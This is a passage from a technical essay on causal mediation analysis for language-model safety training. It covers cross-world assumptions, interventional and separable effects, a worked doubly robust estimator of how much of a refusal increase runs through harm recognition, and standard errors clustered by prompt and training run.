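Developers have an advantage over doctors here because they have the full text of every prompt and can score it for topic, bluntness and difficulty. They must score only the prompt, because Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser require every variable in X to precede the treatment. X therefore can't include features of the answer, such as its length or tone, that training may have changed.

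### Confounders that training creates

Safety training may make a model more cautious in general. Caution could make the model quicker both to register harm and to refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as apparent legal risk. Caution would then be a training-induced confounder, because training changes it and it affects both M and Y. A change of tone could also be a confounder when M is a judge model's score, since a stiffer style might affect both the score and the refusal. Altered circuits elsewhere in the network could be confounders too. The neurons that Feng and colleagues suppressed in QwQ-32B affected both mentions of testing and refusals, mostly without affecting one through the other.

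We can realistically expect several such changes at once. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after training on preferences between answers. When the researchers grouped test prompts and training examples by their effect on the model's activations, they found separate clusters for compliance with harmful requests, for formatting and for wordier greetings.

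Measuring caution does not solve the problem. Call it L, with values L(0) before training and L(1) after. The cross-world outcome is then

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))).

The calculation requires the same prompt's new caution for the direct route to refusal and its old caution for the route through the reading. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call a variable like L a "recanting witness" because it takes its treated value along one path and its untreated value along the other. They proved that such an effect cannot in general be computed, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables.

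A small example in the spirit of their proof shows why. There are three equally common kinds of prompt, which the analyst cannot tell apart, and two possible stories about what training did:

| Kind of prompt | Cautious before | Cautious after, story A | Cautious after, story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

The reading is positive exactly when the model is cautious, and the model refuses if it is cautious or has a positive reading. In both stories, caution and refusals rise from 33% to 67% of prompts, and experiments that set caution or the reading give the same averages. The stories differ when the trained model is given its old readings. In story A it refuses every prompt, because each kind of prompt either makes the model cautious after training or had a positive reading before it, so the NIE is −33 points. In story B it still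 refuses 67%, so the NIE is zero.

With language models, we can easily find out which explanation is true by running both checkpoints on the same prompts. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, recall that Robins and Greenland described the equivalent for patients, a crossover trial in which the effects of the first treatment are gone before the second begins. Such trials are rarely possible in medicine but are routine with a language model that starts each run afresh.

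This is still not enough. For the second kind of prompt, the calculation requires the behaviour of a trained model that is cautious but has a negative reading, and that combination never occurs in data. We can calculate that behaviour in the example only because we were given the rule for refusal.

The NIE can still be identified if all the relationships are linear, because training then adds the same amount of caution to every prompt, so L(0) determines L(1). As Andrews and Didelez show, the NIE is then the effect of M on Y multiplied by the whole effect of training on M, including the part that runs through caution. The NIE can also be identified if the gap between the two checkpoints is the same at every value of M. The refusal example does not meet this condition, since training adds 10 points without recognition and 40 with it. Linearity is hard to believe for a yes/no outcome like refusal,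 and safety training may be meant to change both how often a model notices harm and how it responds.

### When the prompt fixes the activation

Researchers often take a probe reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model has sampled any output. The prompt and the weights completely determine the activation at that point, so repeated runs of the same checkpoint on the same prompt give the same reading, even though the sampled answers can differ.

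Adjusting for the entire prompt removes the variation in M that the formula needs, because each model then has only one reading at each value of X. The formula requires the trained model's refusal rate on a prompt when M has the old model's reading, but the trained model has that reading only if training left it unchanged. On those prompts the indirect effect is zero by definition. An indirect effect is possible only on prompts where training changed the reading, and there the required rate is missing however many more runs are done.

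The alternative is to adjust for fewer features of the prompt, such as topic and a bluntness score, so that prompts in the same group have different readings. Those differences must still come from the wording. If two blunt requests about explosives get different readings because one mentions a school, the mention may also affect refusal by another route. The estimate is sound only if the remaining differences in wording affect refusal through the reading alone, which is a strong assumption because the network processes the whole prompt through many channels at once.

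Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed link between prompts and activations can violate positivity. To address this, they compressed both to 25 dimensions, from 768 for the prompts and from 1,536 or 3,072 for the activations. Compression makes different prompts more likely to share an activation, but it also discards details of the prompt that could be confounders. The analyst can't tell from the data how much to compress.

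Because written reasoning is sampled, researchers can compare different runs on the same prompt. A model may mention a test in 40 of 100 such runs, for example. But the runs also differ in the text before the mention. If an early sentence such as "this could hurt someone" makes both a mention and a refusal more likely, it is a confounder, and it is a training-induced one because training affects how often such sentences appear. Activations recorded while the model writes have the same problem. They vary between runs only because the preceding text does, and that text also shapes the rest of the answer.

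Positivity can also fail when the intermediate measure is written reasoning. In the invented case where recognising harm caused the model both to mention a test and to refuse, the trained model mentioned a test on every moderately harmful request. Adjusting for the type of request would therefore leave no runs from which to learn how it treats such a request when it doesn't mention a test.

### The cross-world objection

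The second step of the derivation assumes cross-world independence, meaning that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). How the trained model would respond must be unrelated to how the old one read the prompt. This doesn't follow from the absence of ordinary confounding at each checkpoint, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) singles it out as the assumption that no physical experiment can ensure.

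The disagreement comes from two models of causation. In Pearl's model, each variable is the output of an equation with its own independent source of randomness, which implies cross-world independence. Robins's model involves assumptions about only one intervention at a time, so it doesn't specify how a patient's outcome under treatment is related to the same patient's intermediate value without treatment. James Robins and Thomas Richardson argued that science should not depend on assumptions that no experiment could refute.

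Andrews and Didelez give a medical example of how the assumption can fail. Knee surgery improves quality of life, partly by increasing walking speed. Suppose a gene slows walking in people who have not had surgery but has no other effect on their quality of life. In people who have had surgery, the artificial joint removes the gene's effect on walking, but the gene causes scarring that lowers quality of life. The gene does not confound the relationship between walking speed and quality of life within either group, but it links M(0) to Y(1, m) and so biases the NIE.

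Code words in harmful requests could have the same role. The old model cannot decode them, so they lower its harm readings. Training teaches the model to recognise harm equally well with or without code words, and to refuse in direct response to them. The code words then affect the old model's readings and the new model's refusals, but never both at the same checkpoint.

Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of the surgery example to see how much this could matter. With a yes/no outcome, the bias in the direct effect stayed within 4 percentage points, though this was almost 70% of its correct size. In settings they considered medically implausible, the bias was 18 points.

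They also give bounds that don't assume cross-world independence, for cases where all the variables are binary. In the refusal example, these bounds put the cross-world mean between 20% and 60%, and so the NIE between 18 and 58 points. Even without that assumption, then, some of the improvement ran through recognition. But the share mediated could be anywhere from 37% to 118%, so the 61% estimate depends heavily on cross-world independence, which is an assumption about two checkpoints at once. The bounds still require the reading to be unconfounded at each checkpoint.

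For safety training, I think the objection has less force than in medicine, because developers can observe both worlds. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, show that the problem changes if there is a "susceptibility marker", a characteristic present before treatment that reveals what M would be in a given arm. They do not expect to find one in most medical settings. A developer can get something close to one by running the old checkpoint on the prompt. When the prompt fully determines the reading, M(0) is a fact about the prompt, like its length. The cross-world mean then becomes the average behaviour of a single model, the trained one, with its reading on each prompt set to a value the developer already knows.

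This also allows a partial test. Among prompts that the trained model recognises as harmful, the developer can compare refusal rates for those the old model recognised and those it missed. If the rates differ, the old reading carries information about how the trained model responds, and the analyst should include it in X. Similar rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the test cannot show how the trained model would treat a newly recognised prompt if it failed to recognise it. So the old reading can answer the cross-world objection, but the confounding and positivity problems remain.

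### Interventional effects

One way to avoid cross-world independence is to estimate something else. Let G(a) be a reading drawn at random from those that checkpoint a gives to prompts with the same X. The interventional indirect effect is

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

The draw is random, so it is unrelated to how the particular prompt would turn out. Confounders that training induces no longer prevent estimation either, if the analyst measures them. The analyst finds the trained model's refusal rate for each combination of caution and reading, averages these rates over post-training levels of caution, and compares the results under the old and new distributions of readings.

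When there is no such confounder, this reduces to the mediation formula, and the refusal example again gives 30 points. But the number now supports a weaker claim, about the difference in refusals between giving each prompt a random reading from the trained model's distribution over similar prompts and giving it one from the old model's. Nabi and Benkeser remark that doctors would rarely carry out a randomised regime of this kind, and developers would probably not want to deploy one either.

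A more serious objection, from Miles, is that the effect can be non-zero even when M carries the effect of treatment for nobody. This example has the same structure as Miles's counterexample. The untrained model refuses nothing and its readings are always negative. On half the prompts, training installs a refusal habit and makes the reading positive as a by-product, but the model refuses regardless of the reading. On the other half, the reading stays negative and the trained model complies, although a positive reading would make it refuse. The NIE is zero because training changes the reading only on prompts where the reading doesn't affect refusal.

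When readings are drawn at random from the trained distribution, half are positive, so half of the prompts without the habit get a positive reading and the model refuses them. That adds 25 points to the refusal rate. Readings from the untrained distribution add nothing, so the interventional indirect effect is 25 points. The trained model refuses 50% of prompts, but it would refuse 75% with random readings from its own distribution. The interventional effects therefore sum to 75 points, although training raised refusals by only 50.

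Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated this kind of case and considered it extremely unusual, since it requires no overlap between the people whose M changes and the people for whom M matters. Miles replies that ruling it out is a further assumption, and that even then the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. In safety training, complete separation seems unlikely, but partial separation seems quite likely, because training may change readings most on borderline prompts while recognition matters most on other prompts. A developer should therefore worry less about finding an effect where none exists than about finding one that is considerably too large or too small.

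Drawing readings separately for each prompt would remove the discrepancy in the example, because the prompts without the habit would keep their negative readings. It would also bring back the positivity problem, because a reading at the end of a prompt can take only one value for that prompt. The interventional effect is most useful for questions about distributions, such as what would happen if a new jailbreak suppressed recognition on a random selection of prompts.

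### Splitting the training instead

Separable effects shift attention from M to the treatment. Suppose the training change has two components, one that affects refusal only by changing recognition, A_M, and one that affects it only in other ways, A_Y. Write Y(a_M, a_Y) for the outcome with each component on or off. The separable indirect effect is

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 1)],

the behaviour of the fully trained model minus that of a model trained without the recognition component. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint in the presence of competing events* (2026) illustrates the idea with chemotherapy, which one could regard as having a component that causes toxicity and another that kills cancer cells.

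Medical researchers cannot split a chemotherapy molecule into its components, so they usually estimate separable effects from the undivided treatment. This requires a further assumption, the dismissible components condition, which can fail if there are treatment-induced confounders or unmeasured common causes of M and Y. A model developer, however, may be able to train the components separately. If the split is clean, the four cells of the refusal grid correspond to four real models: one with neither component (29%), one with only the recognition component (44%), one with only the other component (48%) and one with both (78%). The developer can then calculate the indirect effect without a mediation formula, by subtracting one measured refusal rate from another (78% − 48% = 30 percentage points).

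The difficulty is now ensuring that each part of the training data affects only what it is meant to affect. If the data that teach recognition also make the model more cautious, the measured effect includes caution's direct influence on refusal. If caution comes from the other data instead, the effect leaves out any recognition that caution produces. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) concludes that separable effects do not capture the full indirect effect when there is such a confounder. They still have a clear meaning, because they describe what happens when a developer includes or omits a particular part of the training.

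Goodfire's researchers ran a similar experiment. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Afterwards it often complied, although it still refused the same requests without the instruction. To find the training data responsible, the researchers took 150 prompts on which the checkpoints from before and after training differed, and computed the average difference in activations between the new and old answers. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched the direction of that average.

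Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining from the same starting checkpoint cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, measured on 120 separate prompts. Tests of mathematics, instruction-following and excessive refusal showed no loss. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs, instead of removing them, cut the rate by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. The training answers came from 20 models, and leaving out the data from the four most problematic models cut the rate by 84%.

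The 63% is good causal evidence about a component of the training, because the researchers actually trained the model without it. This evidence requires no assumption about hidden confounders of M and Y. The 63% is a percentage of the final rate of harmful answers, so if the starting checkpoint already gave some, the removed pairs account for more than 63% of the *increase*. The 78% has a different meaning because the swapped pairs teach refusal, so the comparison is no longer between training with a component and training without it.

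The experiment does not show what happened inside the model between data and behaviour. The researchers chose the pairs for their resemblance to the harmful behaviour, not for their effect on a separate measure such as harm recognition, so the 63% cannot be attributed to a change in any M. To estimate a separable effect, a developer would select the data expected to change M, retrain without them, and check that M returns to its old value while the other effects of training remain. Developers cannot reliably select these data by reading them. One of Goodfire's clusters contained harmful requests that the model had learned to answer, matched with training pairs in which the accepted response was a refusal.

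## Doubly robust estimation, step by step

Retraining a model without one component of its data is expensive, and often nobody knows which data to leave out. Most developers will therefore have to estimate the cross-world mean from ordinary test results for two checkpoints. In the refusal example, those results form a table like this:

| Training run | Prompt | Topic (X) | Checkpoint (A) | Harm reading (M) | Refused (Y) |
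|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | fraud | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is one answer by one checkpoint to one prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 20 answers sampled per prompt from each of two checkpoints, the table has 40,000 rows. It has far fewer independent observations, and how many depends on what the developer wants to conclude.

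### Answers, prompts and training runs

Sampling more answers to the same prompt shows more precisely how a checkpoint responds to that prompt, and adding prompts shows how the two checkpoints respond to prompts of that kind. A claim about a training method needs repeated training runs, because neither step shows what would happen if the developer repeated the safety training with a different random seed. The seed sets the order of the training examples and other chance features of a run.

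False replication means counting related measurements as independent ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of an analyst who treats 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 separate participants. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that if the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling more answers to each question removes at most two thirds of the variance in a model's average score. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Questions can also be related to each other. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

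Some safety researchers already handle this well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one measurement, counting each row as a unit would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Differences between training runs are harder to deal with because most studies have only one run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model "artifact", meaning one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different seeds.

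Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, show how much a seed can matter for safety. They fine-tuned small models on harmless instruction data, five times for each combination of model and dataset, and then gave them 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. If we treat the 440 prompts as the only source of uncertainty, the 95% confidence intervals are 69–77% and 78–86%, which don't overlap. A researcher who compared one model from each seed would therefore report a clear difference between two identical training methods.

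Suppose a developer repeats the safety training five times and tests each resulting model on its own set of 1,000 prompts. The average refusal rate is 78%, and the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The correct variance is the sum of 4²/5 = 3.2 from the runs and about 0.34 from the prompts, so the standard error is √3.54 = 1.9 points. A confidence interval based on the 0.6-point standard error is less than a third as wide as it should be.

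Survey researchers express this inflation as a design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per run and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same run. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends the same reasoning for model evaluations. In the example ρ is only 0.0093, but with 1,000 prompts per run, ignoring the correlation makes the estimated variance ten times too small. Testing each model on 10,000 prompts would reduce the standard error only from 1.9 to 1.8 points. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) derives the general result that when researchers assign a treatment to whole clusters, part of the error depends only on the number of clusters.

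A larger standard error isn't always the right one, though. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated data in which adjusting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100. The smaller figure was correct because every cluster in the population was in the sample and treatment varied at random within clusters. They argue that whether to adjust depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatment, and that researchers can't decide it from correlations in the data.

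In safety training, the unit therefore depends on the conclusion. If a developer only wants to know about the two checkpoints, no other training run is relevant, and the prompt is the unit. If the claim is about the method, the runs are a sample from all the runs that could have happened. For its training comparisons, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports one interval across seeds, treating the test set as fixed, and another across test problems, treating the seeds as fixed.

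The developer also has to decide which part of training to repeat. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often their models failed to refuse. They attribute 49% of the variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later safety training. A developer who repeats only the safety training can therefore support a claim only about that training applied to one base model. A broader claim needs several base models, each compared with its own safety-trained version, the paired design that Sellam and colleagues recommend.

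Seeds don't affect every measure equally. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and the variation between three seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. M could be stable across runs while Y varies, or the reverse, so a developer should check both.

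### The influence function

An influence function describes how much each row moves an estimate. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser derived the efficient influence function for the cross-world mean, which gives the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without further assumptions about the data.

It uses three ingredients that the analyst may have to model:

- The outcome model, μ(m, x) = E[Y | A=1, M=m, X=x], is the trained model's refusal rate for each reading and kind of prompt.
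- The mediator model, f(m | a, x) = P(M=m | A=a, X=x), is how often each reading occurs at each checkpoint.
- The treatment model gives π₁ and π₀, the probabilities that a row comes from the trained or the untrained checkpoint. In general these may depend on X.

From the outcome and mediator models, the analyst calculates η(x) = Σₘ μ(m, x) × f(m | 0, x), which is the mediation formula for prompts of kind x. Each row then gets a score:

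score = (A/π₁) × [f(M | 0, X) / f(M | 1, X)] × [Y − μ(M, X)]
  + ((1 − A)/π₀) × [μ(M, X) − η(X)]
  + η(X)

The influence function is this score minus the true cross-world mean, and the estimate is the average score over all rows.

The last line of the score is the plug-in prediction. An analyst who completely trusted the outcome and mediator models could just average η(X).

The middle line applies only to untrained rows. It compares the trained model's predicted refusal rate, given the reading the old model actually gave, with η(X). If the mediator model is wrong about how often the old model recognises harm, this term corrects the plug-in prediction.

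The top line applies only to trained rows and corrects errors in the outcome model. It weights the difference between the trained model's actual and predicted behaviour by how much more common the row's reading was before training than after. Readings typical of the old model get more weight because the cross-world mean describes the trained model with the old model's readings.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser prove that the estimate is consistent (it converges on the true cross-world mean as the data grow) if any two of the three models are correct, even if the analyst doesn't know which two. They call this triple robustness.

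When both checkpoints answer every prompt equally often, π₁ and π₀ are exactly ½ for every kind of prompt. The treatment model is then correct by design, and "doubly robust" here means that it is enough for either the outcome model or the mediator model to be correct as well.

The same design makes the score simpler. If we average the trained and untrained rows for one prompt, η(X) cancels exactly, and the prompt contributes

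r × [Y(1) − μ(M(1), X)] + μ(M(0), X),

where r is the density ratio f(M(1) | 0, X) / f(M(1) | 1, X), evaluated at the trained model's reading. The analyst therefore needs to predict the trained model's refusals and estimate r, but does not need a separate model for η.

### The refusal example by hand

This example runs both checkpoints on the same 100 prompts, with no X to adjust for. At the known rates, the trained model recognises harm in 80 prompts and refuses 72 of those, plus 6 of the other 20. The untrained model recognises harm in 30. The density ratio of untrained to trained is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 when the model recognises harm and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 when it doesn't. Dividing by π₁ = ½ doubles these to 0.75 and 7.

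With the correct outcome model, μ is 0.9 for a positive reading and 0.3 for a negative one, so η is 0.48. A trained row with a positive reading that ends in refusal scores

0.75 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.48 = 0.555.

An untrained row with a positive reading scores

2 × (0.9 − 0.48) + 0.48 = 1.32.

Whether the untrained model refused makes no difference, because its refusals play no part in the cross-world mean.

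Now suppose the analyst's outcome model ignores M and predicts a 78% refusal rate for every trained row. The plug-in prediction is then 78%, which would make the NIE zero. The scores for both outcome models are as follows:

| Checkpoint | M | Behaviour | Rows | Score, correct outcome model | Score, wrong outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | refuses | 72 | 0.555 | 0.945 |
| Trained | 1 | complies | 8 | −0.195 | 0.195 |
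| Trained | 0 | refuses | 6 | 5.38 | 2.32 |
| Trained | 0 | complies | 14 | −1.62 | −4.68 |
| Untrained | 1 | either | 30 | 1.32 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 0 | either | 70 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | | | 200 | **0.48** | **0.48** |

Both averages are 48%, so the NIE is 30 points either way. Individual scores can be negative or greater than 1, since only their average estimates a refusal rate. With the wrong outcome model, most of the correction comes from the 14 trained rows where the reading was negative and the model complied. The outcome model predicted a 78% refusal rate for those rows, and their large weight pulls the estimate down.

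A wrong mediator model does not bias the estimate if the outcome model is correct. Suppose the analyst believes that the untrained model recognised harm in 50% of prompts, when the true figure is 30%. The plug-in prediction rises to 60%, but μ averages 48% over the untrained model's actual readings, so the untrained-arm correction removes the extra 12 points.

If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 60% and the NIE is 18 points instead of 30. The bias is the sum, over the values of M, of the outcome model's error times the mediator model's error:

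(0.78 − 0.9) × (0.3 − 0.5) + (0.78 − 0.3) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.12.

The bias scales with the product of the two models' errors, so halving both errors would cut it to a quarter, or to 3 points. Two imperfect models can therefore still give a good estimate.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser tested the estimator on simulated data with an outcome model that omitted the interaction between treatment and mediator, which the Baron–Kenny regression also omits. With 600 observations, estimates of the direct effect that relied on this model had a bias of −0.50, compared with 0.004 for the robust estimator. With 1,000 observations, the bias of the non-robust estimates was still −0.48.

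### The algorithm

Real data have many prompt features, and M may be a continuous score, so the analyst can't simply count rows. Modelling the full distribution of M is also difficult. Farbmacher, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning*, avoid this by using Bayes' rule to replace the density ratio with a classifier that predicts which checkpoint produced a row. If e(M, X) is the probability that a row with this reading and these features came from the trained checkpoint, and the table has equally many rows from each, then

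f(M | 0, X) / f(M | 1, X) = (1 − e) / e.

In the example, 110 rows have a positive reading, 80 from the trained model and 30 from the untrained one. So e = 80/110, and (1 − e)/e = 30/80 = 0.375, as before. The classifier must give accurate probabilities, not just guess the right checkpoint most of the time.

The whole procedure is:

1. Split the prompts into five groups, keeping all the rows for a prompt together.
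2. Set one group aside. On the trained rows of the other four, fit the outcome model, which predicts Y from M and X.
3. On all the rows of those four groups, fit the classifier, which predicts A from M and X.
4. Use both models to calculate each prompt's contribution in the group set aside.
5. Repeat until every group has been the one set aside.
6. Average the contributions to get the cross-world mean, and subtract it from the trained model's refusal rate to get the NIE.
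7. Calculate the standard error at the level that matches the claim.

Steps 1 to 5 are called cross-fitting. Without it, a flexible outcome model could memorise the answers it is later used to predict. In the extreme case, every residual would be zero, so the residuals could not correct the model's errors on new prompts. With cross-fitting, the analyst can use flexible methods such as random forests or neural networks. Farbmacher and colleagues show that each model's error generally only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 rows, for example, two errors of about 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error.

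Statisticians disagree about whether the split has to keep groups together. *ddml* (2023), which describes software for this kind of estimation, recommends assigning whole clusters to folds. It also suggests using five folds as a baseline and repeating the random split several times. *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) proves that splitting individual rows is enough in large samples. However, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same fold has almost no downside, and it prevents a model from learning the prompt's difficulty from some answers and using that to predict the others.

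In simulations with 200 covariates, Farbmacher and colleagues found that at a sample size of 1,000, the classifier version had slightly less bias and variance than the version that models M directly. At a sample size of 4,000, there was little difference.

For a claim about two checkpoints, let dᵢ be prompt i's contribution to the NIE: its average Y(1) minus its average contribution to the cross-world mean. If the prompts are unrelated, the standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If some are paraphrases of each other, the clustered version adds up the deviations within each cluster c before squaring them:

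standard error = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² ],

where n is the number of prompts and d̄ is the estimated NIE. With 1,000 unrelated prompts and one answer from each checkpoint, the refusal example gives a standard error of about 2 points, and so a 95% interval of about 26 to 34 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

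For a claim about the training method, the simplest approach is to estimate the NIE separately for each run and treat the estimates as the data. Suppose five runs give 22, 27, 30, 33 and 38 points. Their average is 30, with a standard error of 2.7. With five values, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or 22.5 to 37.5 points. Pooling all 5,000 prompt results as if they were independent would give an interval of about 28 to 32 points.

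The same principle holds in *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026), which studies treatments assigned to whole groups. There, the number of groups is the sample size that determines precision. If all the runs use the same prompts, the five-run interval describes the method's effect on those prompts. To generalise to new prompts as well, the analyst can resample runs and prompts together, as Sellam and colleagues do, or use the estimator in *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019), which allows for both groupings.

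### Extreme weights

In the refusal example, the 20 trained rows with a negative reading receive 70% of the total weight, and the 100 weighted rows are about as informative as 39 unweighted ones. If the trained model had missed harm in 2% of prompts instead of 20%, each row with a negative reading would have a weight of 0.7/0.02 = 35, and the estimate would depend mostly on two rows.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser simulated a severe version of this problem, in which some estimated probabilities were as small as 5.5 × 10⁻³³. With 1,000 observations and wrong treatment and outcome models, the average error was about −1.1 million, when the true value was roughly 210. Even with only the treatment model wrong, which the estimator should tolerate in theory, the average error was about 1,900. Developers know the treatment probabilities, so they avoid the worst of these cases, but dividing by a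 tiny mediator probability can have the same effect.

One remedy is to use the weights when fitting the outcome model. With suitable models, the weighted residuals then sum to zero and the estimate becomes an average of predictions, so it stays between 0 and 1 if each prediction is a probability. In the worked example, even the outcome model that ignores M then gives the right answer. The weighted refusal rate among trained rows is (72 × 0.75 + 6 × 7) / (80 × 0.75 + 20 × 7) = 96/200 = 48%. In the simulation with wrong treatment and outcome models, this remedy and a similar adjustment to the treatment probabilities brought the average error from −1.1 million to 1.

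Analysts can also rescale the weights so that they average 1, as *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) does. Farbmacher and colleagues drop rows when the estimated probability in the denominator is below 0.05. Dropping rows makes the estimate more stable, but it then no longer covers the prompts on which the checkpoints differ most. Those may well be the prompts on which training had its largest effect, so a developer should report how many rows were dropped and what they contained.

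### Few training runs

One training run gives no information about variation between runs, however many prompts there are. Two runs give very little. If their NIEs are 27 and 33 points, the average is 30 with a standard error of 3, but a 95% interval has to multiply that error by 12.7, so it runs from −8 to 68.

Software for clustered standard errors still produces an estimate in such cases, but it is usually too small. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8–12%. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) finds that jackknife methods, which repeat the estimate with one cluster left out at a time, remain much more reliable when clusters differ greatly in size. Few developers will repeat an expensive training run 50 times.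 For large models, the realistic choice is to limit the claim to the checkpoints studied and use smaller models to study variation between runs.

### A high-dimensional M

The classifier makes it technically easy to use thousands of activations as M instead of a single reading. But training usually changes many activations slightly, and together these changes can reveal which checkpoint produced a row.

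Suppose M consists of 1,000 independent, normally distributed activations, and training shifts each by a tenth of a standard deviation. A classifier could identify the checkpoint 52% of the time from one activation and 94% of the time from all 1,000. The average squared weight is e^(1,000 × 0.1²) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 10,000 trained rows have an effective sample size of less than one. Hardly any trained rows look like untrained ones, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the outcome model's extrapolation. A better classifier doesn't help, because the overlap between the checkpoints really has disappeared.

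Reducing the activations to a single probe reading restores overlap, but it also changes the mediator, and a learned compression can introduce its own bias.

### Correct models of confounded data

Double robustness protects against errors in the fitted models, but not against failures of the identifying assumptions. If those assumptions fail, the outcome and mediator models can both be correct and still describe a confounded relationship.

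In the earlier example with blunt and veiled prompts, if the analyst leaves out bluntness, both models can fit the remaining data perfectly. The corrections in the score then average zero, and the doubly robust estimate is 30%, the same as the simple calculation gave, when the correct answer is 50%.

Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, offer a partial check on a developer's belief that the whole effect runs through M. If that belief is true and nothing unmeasured confounds M and Y, Y should not depend on A once we know M and X. They test this with doubly robust scores, and in simulations the test worked well with a few thousand observations. The test rejected the combined hypothesis in both of the randomised experiments they applied it to, one on therapy for maternal depression and one on social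 norms about women's work. A rejection doesn't show whether a direct effect or confounding caused it.

Passing the test isn't proof either, because the invented data in which recognising harm caused both the test mentions and the refusals would pass. In those data, the refusal rates with and without a mention were the same at both checkpoints. Huber and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that causal links always leave a statistical dependence, and they consider violations that affect only unobserved combinations unlikely in most applications. That assumption seems less safe for a model's written reasoning, since a single internal judgement can easily determine both what the model writes and what it does.

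## When the intermediate measure is a trained probe or a judge model

Researchers compute a probe score from the model's activations, and the model's behaviour doesn't normally depend on that score. In the refusal example, M was a probe reading, and the question was how often the trained model would refuse if it kept its old readings. The literal answer is 78%, because changing a recorded reading doesn't change any refusals. The 30-point NIE only makes sense as a claim about something inside the model that the reading represents.

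### The score, the concept and the activations

Activations can be a mediator because the network computes its answer from them. The concept being measured, "the model recognises that this request is harmful", can also be a mediator if some state of the network corresponds to it, which is an empirical claim about that network. The probe's or judge's score can be a mediator only if a developer connects it to behaviour, for example by blocking every answer whose score passes a threshold.

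Written reasoning can itself be a mediator, because a model's later words depend on the words it has already produced. A sentence such as "this may be a test" can change the model's answer, but the label a judge model gives that sentence cannot affect the answer.

Many interventions on the activations can also set the score to the same value. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations. If the sum covers 4,096 activations, fixing the score still leaves 4,095 dimensions in which they can vary, and the model's behaviour may depend on any of them.

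Suppose the probe gives a positive reading when the model either detects violent vocabulary or infers the user's intent. The trained model refuses 60% of the prompts the probe flags because of vocabulary and all of those it flags because of intent. If intent accounts for three quarters of the trained model's positive readings, the model refuses 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 100% = 90% of flagged prompts, as in the refusal example.

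The mediation formula applies that 90% to the 30% of prompts that had a positive reading before training. But if all the old model's positive readings came from vocabulary, the right figure is 60%. The cross-world mean is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 39%, and the NIE is 39 points. If those readings all came from intent, the cross-world mean is 51% and the NIE is 27 points. The readings and refusal rates in the table are the same in both cases.

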